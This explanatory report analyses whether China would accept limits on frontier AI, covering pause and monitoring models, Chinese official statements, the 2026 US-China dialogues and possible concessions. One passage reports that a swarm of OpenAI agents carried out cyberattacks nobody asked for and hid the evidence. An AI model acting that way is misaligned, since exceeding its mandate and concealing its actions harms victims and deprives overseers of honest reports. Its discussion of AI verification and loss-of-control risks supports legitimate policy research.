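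The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to catch up after breaking out. It needs 8.6 months if it breaks out after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the follower has more chips with which to close it. The leader therefore has less time to detect the breakout and respond.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

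| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country would break out. If the other side detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and w the months available to respond. Deterrence requires

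m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w

In Gan's model, neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the assumed price of 27 per unit, that buys 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only if the follower's catch-up time, w, is at least 6.9 months. It drops below that in month 19, and the agreement can no longer sustain itself. The agreement would never start if the price doubled, and would last until almost month 32 if the price halved.

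Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates only illustrate how the agreement weakens. The standard of deterrence is also low. At the start, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so two out of three breakouts would still succeed. Limiting successful breakouts to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

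### Equal compute makes policing harder

The time available to respond depends heavily on the follower's compute. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. The monitoring required is inversely proportional to this time, so deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much (12.0/4.4).

The follower needs less than six months to repeat the leader's progress because the leader made that progress with fewer chips than either country has now. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If it learned anything, it would need even less time.

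For a follower that relies only on its own research, Gan's formula for the catch-up time at the start of a pause simplifies to

T = 12 log₂(1 + 0.293/√r)

where r is the follower's compute as a share of the leader's. The table applies it to the present gap and to smaller ones. The first row uses Parrack's estimate of the national totals, and the second uses the 3.5-fold gap Parrack estimates between leading companies.

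| Follower's compute | Months to catch up | Pause lasts until month | With monitoring at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 of the leader's | 10.9 | 10 | 24 |
| 1/3.5 of the leader's | 7.6 | 2 | 16 |
| Half the leader's | 6.0 | never starts | 11 |
| Equal | 4.4 | never starts | 5 |

A treaty that let China build up to the American level of compute would address the objection that limits lock in its inferiority, but it would be harder to police because Washington would have less than half as long to react to a Chinese breakout. American negotiators could then argue that verification requires keeping the compute gap, and Chinese negotiators would have reason to suspect a pretext, as they did in 2020.

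The conflict is sharpest when the follower builds up to the leader's level. If both countries froze their chips at present levels, compute would stop growing, so the catch-up time would stop shrinking. By the same reasoning, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would need about 15 months to catch up throughout the pause. A freeze would be easier to police but would preserve the gap. If the leader cut its compute to the follower's level, the follower would still need 15 months, but the two would have equal compute and a breakout by the leader would be slower too. This is the AI equivalent of Fu's demand that the United States come down to the Chinese level, and it would require the United States to give up most of the chips its economy uses.

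### Who gains when the agreement ends

A follower deciding whether to join must also consider its position once the limits are lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this without a formal game. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute, and reviews how comparable arms and environmental treaties end. None of these treaties specifies conditions for ending it once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set rules for a member that wants to leave.

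Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, such as progress on preventing AI from escaping human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long.

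Finke notes that incentives to join may be sensitive to the capability gap, but does not calculate who would gain when the treaty ended. A cap on training alone would favour the country with more chips. Finke expects developers to prepare for expiry if they are confident the treaty will not be renewed, and a country that can keep buying chips can prepare more. If China obtained only 4% of the world's new capacity while the United States kept its present share, the American advantage in compute would grow from about 7 to 1 to nearly 18 to 1 over five years of an equal training limit, and China would face a worse race afterwards.

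The race could also end soon after a pause. In Gan's main scenario, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. After a three-year pause, it has 64 times as much compute and needs less than four months. Finke's notice period would then be about as long as the whole remaining race. Gan also finds that the leader still finishes first even if the follower secretly breaks the pause on the first day and the leader waits the full three years to respond. The follower gains a temporary lead, which is worth having only if it can use it before the pause ends.

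A follower that expects its own chip industry to catch up could accept a few years of restraint and resume competing from a stronger position when the agreement expires, much as Japan left the naval treaty when it no longer accepted its ratio. A fixed term therefore appeals most to the country that expects to gain ground while it lasts. A follower that expects to lose ground should want a longer agreement, or one that limits chips as well as training.

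### Beliefs about catastrophe, catching up and cheating

Gan's payoffs can represent both of the follower's incentives with one change. Gan gives the follower the same share of control whether both countries pause or both race. If the two shares can differ, the follower prefers a pause when

(1 − p₀)(Y + χₚZ) − d > (1 − p₂)(Y + χᵣZ) − c

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if both sides pause, p₂ is the chance if both race, Y is the value of survival, Z is the value of control, and d and c are the costs of pausing and racing. The follower's share of control is χₚ after a pause and χᵣ after a race. The share χₚ is smaller than χᵣ if a pause locks in the follower's inferiority, and larger if the follower expects to lose a race.

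If the follower expected a race to give it half of control and saw no danger of catastrophe, it would accept a pause only if that left it with at least 35% of control. At Gan's risk levels, it would accept as little as 8%, because a race is much more likely than a pause to destroy what both countries are competing for.

Greater fear of catastrophe does not always help deter a breakout. When Gan raises the chance of catastrophe in a race to 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Roussel and colleagues' model avoids this problem because no one in it has to carry out a threat.

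*Catching up.* The next table includes the cost of monitoring and keeps Gan's other numbers, with 12 months to respond.

| Follower's share after a race | After a pause | Findings a month needed | Findings the follower would pay for | Can the pause start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 0.055 | 0.042 | No |
| 35% | 40% | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |

The follower would reject a pause that gives it 40% of control if it thinks it could win 50% by racing, but would accept the same pause if it expects only 35%. The Soviet refusals and Japan's acceptance followed this pattern.

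The agreement can also fail if the follower is too pessimistic about its prospects in a race. With these payoffs, a follower that expects a race to give it less than a third of control would not resume racing after catching the leader cheating, because the gain would be too small to justify the added danger and expense. The leader could then break out of the agreement without fear of a response.

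Paying to monitor for cheating narrows the range of acceptable terms more than any other factor here. If the follower didn't have to pay for monitoring, it would accept a share as low as 8%. Once both countries have to pay for enough monitoring to prevent a breakout, that minimum rises to about 43%. Cheaper verification would therefore allow a much less equal deal to hold.

How people behave in an actual race is harder to establish. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players chose unsafe development more often after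 their opponent had done so. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

Players who were ahead took fewer risks after both had chosen safely, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the test in advance. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe that would harm both. It modestly supports the idea that followers race harder, but because players could not propose a limit, it provides no evidence that followers would refuse a treaty.

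### What the models leave out

All these games treat a country as a single actor with fixed preferences. But the decisions on the test ban and the battleship ratio depended on arguments between diplomats and officers, and companies now have their own interests too. Gan counts only the expense of monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspections also endanger the inspected country. If China feared that inspectors would reveal where its data centers were vulnerable, it would accept less monitoring than Gan's calculation allows.

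Countries could also sabotage each other's AI development instead of racing or pausing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation brings the most growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. A follower able to damage the leader's data centers might see less need for a treaty, or have more to offer in return for one.

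The side behind may not become steadily more or less willing to join limits on AI as the gap widens. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower with little capability holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that when the rewards of leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only at some sizes of gap. An estimate of the American lead is therefore not enough to predict whether China would join.

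Most of the models also assume that both countries estimate the danger equally. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising and bringing a moratorium closer, but most of their evidence consists of American polls, open letters by Western scientists and executives, and new institutions in Britain and the United States. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.) In the worked example, once C reaches 0.70 the leader pauses whatever the follower does, while the follower joins only at 1.57, so Western opinion is evidence about the country that needs less persuading.

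## What China has said and done about limits on AI

No government is known to have formally proposed to China a limit on AI models, training or chips. Private researchers wrote the detailed proposals, including the draft agreement of November 2025, and President Donald Trump has argued publicly against slowing down. When reporters asked him about it in September 2026, he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Shortly before Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, warned that key groups might not take up the idea of pacing AI unless the American or Chinese government treated it as at least possible.

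China therefore has not refused AI limits in the way it refused trilateral arms control. There are only signals of how it might answer, from officials, state newspapers, scholars and companies. Of these, only the officials speak for the government.

### Texts and talks so far

China has had to decide on several weaker commitments. None of those in the table sets a number.

| Date | Subject | China's answer |
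|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, at a British summit | Signed |
| May 2024 | Talks with the United States in Geneva on AI risks | Attended, but objected to American chip controls |
| September 2024 | Non-binding text on the responsible military use of AI, in Seoul | Declined |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed with the United States |
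| May 2026 | New AI dialogue with the United States | Agreed |
| September 2026 | Channel for handling AI incidents with the United States | Agreed |

The Seoul text is the closest China has come to refusing a limit on AI. But two months later, Xi agreed with Joe Biden in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). China's general support for rules on military AI, which Fu Cong voiced in 2020, is therefore weak evidence that it would endorse a particular text.

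China is also already under a limit it never accepted, because American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. American companies face no comparable restriction. A freeze on chips would preserve a gap that Washington deliberately helped create. The United States never had this kind of control over China's supply of warheads.

### The slow-down dispute of September 2026

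The sharpest Chinese reaction so far was to a proposal from an AI executive. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him.

In January, Amodei still thought slowing AI development was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He changed his mind because companies were making faster progress in using AI to design the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and hidden the evidence.

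Two days after the essay appeared, a Reuters reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

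Guo was probably objecting to the portrayal of China rather than to the idea of slowing down, though his answer sounds like a rejection of the slowdown in English. The financial news service Yicai, in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), says the question was about American companies that called China's AI a threat. The English transcript has "fear-mongering", while the Chinese wording is about spreading "threat narratives".

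Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and Guo gave a much milder answer, which appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He said that China took the risks of AI seriously and that it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He neither endorsed a slowdown nor ruled one out.

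The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, was far harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw little difference between American executives who wanted to slow down and American officials who refused to. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, and wanted "others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called safety a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming edge. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

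These articles still acknowledged the danger. The editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported the argument that no "winner" of the race could escape AI's risks. The newspaper mostly objected to the people proposing a slowdown and their motives.

A report that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's AI slowdown plan is based on a mistake about dates. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The article it cites, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), places the ministry's remarks several days before the essay, in response to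 American accusations that Chinese companies distil American models.

### Why a call for safety looked like containment

In the essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers. He said openly that such measures, done well, "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that these positions contradicted each other.

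From an American point of view, chip controls and a slowdown fit together, because a leader that slows down alone gradually loses its lead, and chip controls would extend that lead, allowing a longer slowdown. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept up their present pace, an eight-month lead would last 16 months, and a 24-month lead would last four years. For China, however, the plan means falling further behind first and discussing joint restraint later. The Soviet Union objected to a similar order of events in the Baruch Plan.

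Anthropic had already set out this order in *2028* (2026), a paper published on 14 May while Trump was visiting Beijing. The paper argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. Recent estimates put the current lead at six to nine months. *2028* supports safety talks with Chinese experts but argues that they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It also argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate.

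A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised the paper as a call for measures "to slow China's AI development". Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies Chinese AI, criticised it in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, and argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants, especially if chips become a means of verifying agreements. One likely reason is that the controls could push Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and inspectors could not then rely on devices built into American ones.

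Ding grants that the controls might still be worthwhile. But they make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a slowdown. If a company calls for restraint and for handicapping its rival in the same essay, the rival cannot easily tell how sincere the call for restraint is.

Anthropic does not make American policy, and Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation rather than terms for a treaty. But Chinese readers could find similar priorities in Washington. In the week after the first essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important.

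### Would Beijing treat an AI limit as arms control?

Tong Zhao, whose work on nuclear weapons explains much of China's distrust of arms control, sees the same attitude towards AI. In The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), he says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The article adds that China's memory of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century has made officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or "lock them into a second-tier status". This is similar to China's objection to a freeze on nuclear warheads. The article is describing officials' general attitude, and doesn't quote any of them making this argument about AI.

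In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing would see any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as a form of arms control. McGuire ran American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them say Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

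McGuire also cites the Geneva talks of May 2024, the first between the two governments on AI. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. If so, China treated safety as something to trade for chips. Both accounts probably come from the American side, though, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, says the talks led to the agreement on nuclear weapons later that year.

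McGuire argues that a meaningful agreement is impossible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating. He would therefore tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months, and he expects that a weaker China would welcome even modest limits on American AI. Japan's acceptance of the battleship ratio partly supports this argument. But Japan also received compensation, and American industry was outbuilding Japan without trying to cripple its shipyards.

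The argument also depends on what Chinese leaders believe about their prospects, and the public evidence conflicts. Chinese state media present the country as catching up. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media attributed Trump's interest in an AI summit to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. But according to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies have said publicly that they worry a shortage of chips will leave them further behind. Anthropic suspects that officials and state media play down the export controls to influence American policy. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it wants tighter controls. The executives also have an interest, since they want more chips.

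### Chinese warnings about losing control

Xi gave the most authoritative signal of openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that with AI advancing at a staggering speed, countries had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

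MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, looked for encouraging statements, but no official in its collection endorses a cap on training or chips. A government could do everything on Xi's list without slowing its own developers. At the same conference, Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

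According to one report, in The Economist, Chinese diplomats have gone further and "floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development", but the report gives no names, dates or terms. A pause could mean anything from an emergency stop for a dangerous system to a halt at the leader's present level, which would let China catch up. Still, if the report is right, some Chinese officials have suggested a limit that their American counterparts have not proposed.

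China's scientists are more explicit. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, or a practical method for doing it. If so, superintelligence would be dangerous whichever country built it first, and even a country expecting to win the race should want to slow down. The Economist reports that Zeng and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, called the same month for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI.

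Zeng had also signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4, so the pause would have restrained American developers first. His signature shows that he fears advanced AI, but it doesn't show that he would accept a limit that left China behind.

Other Chinese experts prefer narrower cooperation. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views from around the time of Trump's visit in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She suggested exchanges on testing models, joint exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents, since one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured sharing incident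 reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance rules set by the United States alone.

Cai's condition would matter for verification, because an agreement that relied on American tests and inspectors would conflict with it even if both countries had the same limits. Xiao wrote in 2025 that the two countries should rebuild trust to address the "existential risks of AI". In September she told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage, a remark that could wrongly suggest she opposes restraint if read alone.

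American sceptics reply that China's professed concern is for show. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that it was meant "to make the Americans look bad". The conduct of Chinese companies partly supports this view. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. But The Economist suggests that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to be so dangerous, and Hajdari cites observers who say that many of the companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training. The record is also better evidence about the companies than about the state. Chinese models must pass a government review before release, so Beijing already has some of the means to enforce a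 limit at home.

### The agreements of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, after a two-year break. The Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's topics. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had earlier spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

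Bessent's aim would affect China more than the United States, although it sounds neutral. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. A rule against releasing powerful weights would therefore restrict Chinese developers more, even if it didn't limit chips or training. Cai had already warned against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models as a security matter.

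After their September summit in Washington, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks for November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments' statements included this, although China's was one page long and gave little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government announced any limit on AI development.

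Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had used the same phrase in his July speech, so China went no further in public than it had before. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The strongest version of what China accepted comes only from the American side, as with the nuclear offer Trump described the same week.

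### Talks without numbers, again

In nuclear diplomacy, China took part in broad multilateral discussions but avoided numbers for its own arsenal. Its record on AI looks similar so far. It has signed general declarations, prefers the United Nations to a group of leading powers, and has accepted no limit on what its developers may build. This is weaker evidence that China is avoiding a numerical cap on AI than it seems, because nobody has proposed one. Washington asked China to discuss a cap on warheads but has never asked it to discuss a cap on AI.

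China has been more willing to discuss the risks of AI than those of nuclear weapons. McGuire, who distrusts China's motives, says it long sought a dialogue on AI safety, whereas it left Washington's 2019 invitation to a strategic security dialogue unanswered for months. It also accepted an AI incident channel less than five months after agreeing to talk. Chinese leaders may take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than the risk of accidental nuclear war. They may also hope, as McGuire believes, that talking will get them chips. Better relations could explain the change too, since the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

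Chinese officials have also argued differently about AI than about nuclear weapons. When they refused trilateral nuclear arms control, they nearly always cited the size of the arsenals. On AI, they complain about export controls and hegemony. The argument that a limit would fix China in second place has come mainly from foreign analysts and from experts quoted in the state press. Officials might adopt that argument as soon as they received a real proposal. But the government has not yet committed itself to rejecting limits on those grounds, so it could accept one without contradicting years of its own statements.

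China can easily say it is open to limits on AI before it has an offer to accept or reject. In the 1980s it dropped the specific figure from its condition for joining nuclear talks, and its support for keeping AI under human control could become similarly vague if the United States proposed a limit that stopped Chinese developers from training a particular model.

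## Terms that might win the weaker side's consent

Washington has asked China to join nuclear talks many times, but has rarely said what China would get in return. It hasn't proposed any limit on AI. Analysts have suggested various terms that might persuade a weaker side to accept a limit. Most would require the stronger side to give up something it values.

### Cutting the American arsenal first

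According to Trump, China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. The table applies these terms to total inventories in January 2026 and compares the result with the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030.

| Total warheads | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5,042 | 620 | 8.1 | 4,422 |
| The United States cuts 2,000 and China stops | 3,042 | 620 | 4.9 | 2,422 |
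| No deal, and China reaches 1,000 | 5,042 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 4,042 |

The exchange would lower the ratio from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. China could reach almost the same ratio without a deal by building another 380 warheads. The deal would save China that expense and leave it facing a much smaller American arsenal.

How much the United States would give up depends on which warheads count. If its 1,342 retired warheads counted toward the 2,000, it would lose only 658 usable ones, or 18% of its stockpile. China could fairly object that scrapping retired weapons is little sacrifice. Trump seems to have assumed that retired warheads would not count. He told Reuters on the flight home that a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons would find it very hard to give up half of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). Four thousand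 is close to the usable stockpile of 3,700. Taking all 2,000 from that stockpile would leave 1,700 American warheads against Russia's 4,400, so Washington would probably insist that Moscow cut too.

Trump called the difficulty psychological, but there is also a practical one. PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2* reproduces SIPRI's figure of 5,328 American warheads in January 2024, so the total has since fallen by about 143 a year. At that pace, dismantling 2,000 would take about 14 years. The United States could take them out of service much sooner, but China has asked for irreversible cuts. American policy may also be moving away from cuts. SIPRI expects the United States to deploy more warheads in the years ahead, and reports that American nuclear advocates are pushing for this in response to China's buildup.

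In AI, a single cut would not restrain the leader for long. Two thousand warheads are 40% of the American total. If the United States shut down the same share of its AI compute, its lead over China would fall from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But if its remaining compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has recently, it would be back to its original level in less than seven months. China would therefore also want a limit on what the United States could build afterwards. The United States would be switching off chips that its companies use every day.

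China has hinted at a first step the United States could take as the leader in AI. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for AI talks. It said that the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", and suggested investigations and outside audits of companies such as Anthropic. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that Washington has already met most of this condition. The government had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. But the federal rules for releasing models were still secret, and CCTV had asked for public ones. Publishing them would be a far smaller concession than giving up chips.

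### Inspecting mostly the leader

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which the weaker side gets unusually good terms. An American company, working with the government, builds an AI system that can do almost any remote job. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop superintelligence, and threatens war if they continue. To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments make a "mostly one-directional agreement", under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mainly on the United States because China has little compute to monitor. China might also get the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

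This would address the fear of permanent inferiority, because the agreement would slow the leader while leaving the follower largely free to catch up. It would also spare China most of the exposure that makes inspections unattractive to a weaker side. The United States would have to accept both the slowdown and the exposure. In the scenario, it agrees only because of the threat of war, and the paper presents the scenario as plausible, not as a forecast.

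Some monitoring methods would reveal less to a rival than others. One is to divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the company's code.

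A more ambitious method adds a security processor to each AI chip to verify what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each make one of these processors, so that neither would have to trust the other's design. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. This might satisfy Chinese experts who object to working under American rules, but nobody has yet built a system secure enough for the purpose.

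An agreement that limits only the United States would also be temporary. Gan points out that restraint by one country leaves it exposed, and American leaders would not keep holding back as China caught up. China would eventually have to accept a limit too, so the agreement could only be a first stage.

### A ceiling with room to grow

A common ceiling above the weaker side's level lets it catch up legally. The Beijing expert who suggested 600 warheads in 2019 had this in mind, as did Arbatov with his ceiling of 2,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the closest detailed proposal for AI, but it sets its training ceiling below what both countries have already reached, so it would make them equal by stopping both. The parties could raise or lower the ceiling later, and China's seat on the governing council would let it help write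 the rules, whereas it had no part in writing American export controls.

A ceiling on chips would be different, because a right to grow is worth little to a country that cannot get the chips. If each country could own as much AI compute as the United States has now, China would need to add about six times its present stock to reach the ceiling. Suppose its own factories added 60% of its present stock in the first year, a little more than Huawei's output would provide. China would then reach the ceiling in about ten years if production stayed flat, or in just over three if production grew 2.5-fold a year.

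The United States would give up all its future growth in compute and would have less time to react to Chinese cheating as the gap closed. American negotiators might accept a ceiling more easily if they expected China to take ten years to reach it, but China would then have less reason to want it.

### Payment in chips, models or money

The stronger side could keep the limit as it is and offer the weaker side something else in exchange, as the United States did in 1922 when it agreed not to build new bases in the Pacific. In AI, the obvious thing to offer is access to chips. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after visiting China that American export controls on chips had failed (The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026)). He would consider loosening them in return for an agreement on AI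 safety, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more cautious version, in which countries with effective AI regulation would get access to advanced chips. China could earn looser controls by giving verifiable assurances. The paper concedes that China might find the plan antagonistic, but points out that the existing controls give China no such way to loosen them.

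Chips would address China's complaint better than money would, because they would narrow the gap that worries it. They are a risky concession for the United States for the same reason, and it could not take them back if China broke the agreement. Access to chips in American data centers would be easier to withdraw. But Chinese companies can already train models on American clouds legally, says Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports tighter controls, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The United States therefore cannot offer that access as a concession while it remains legal.

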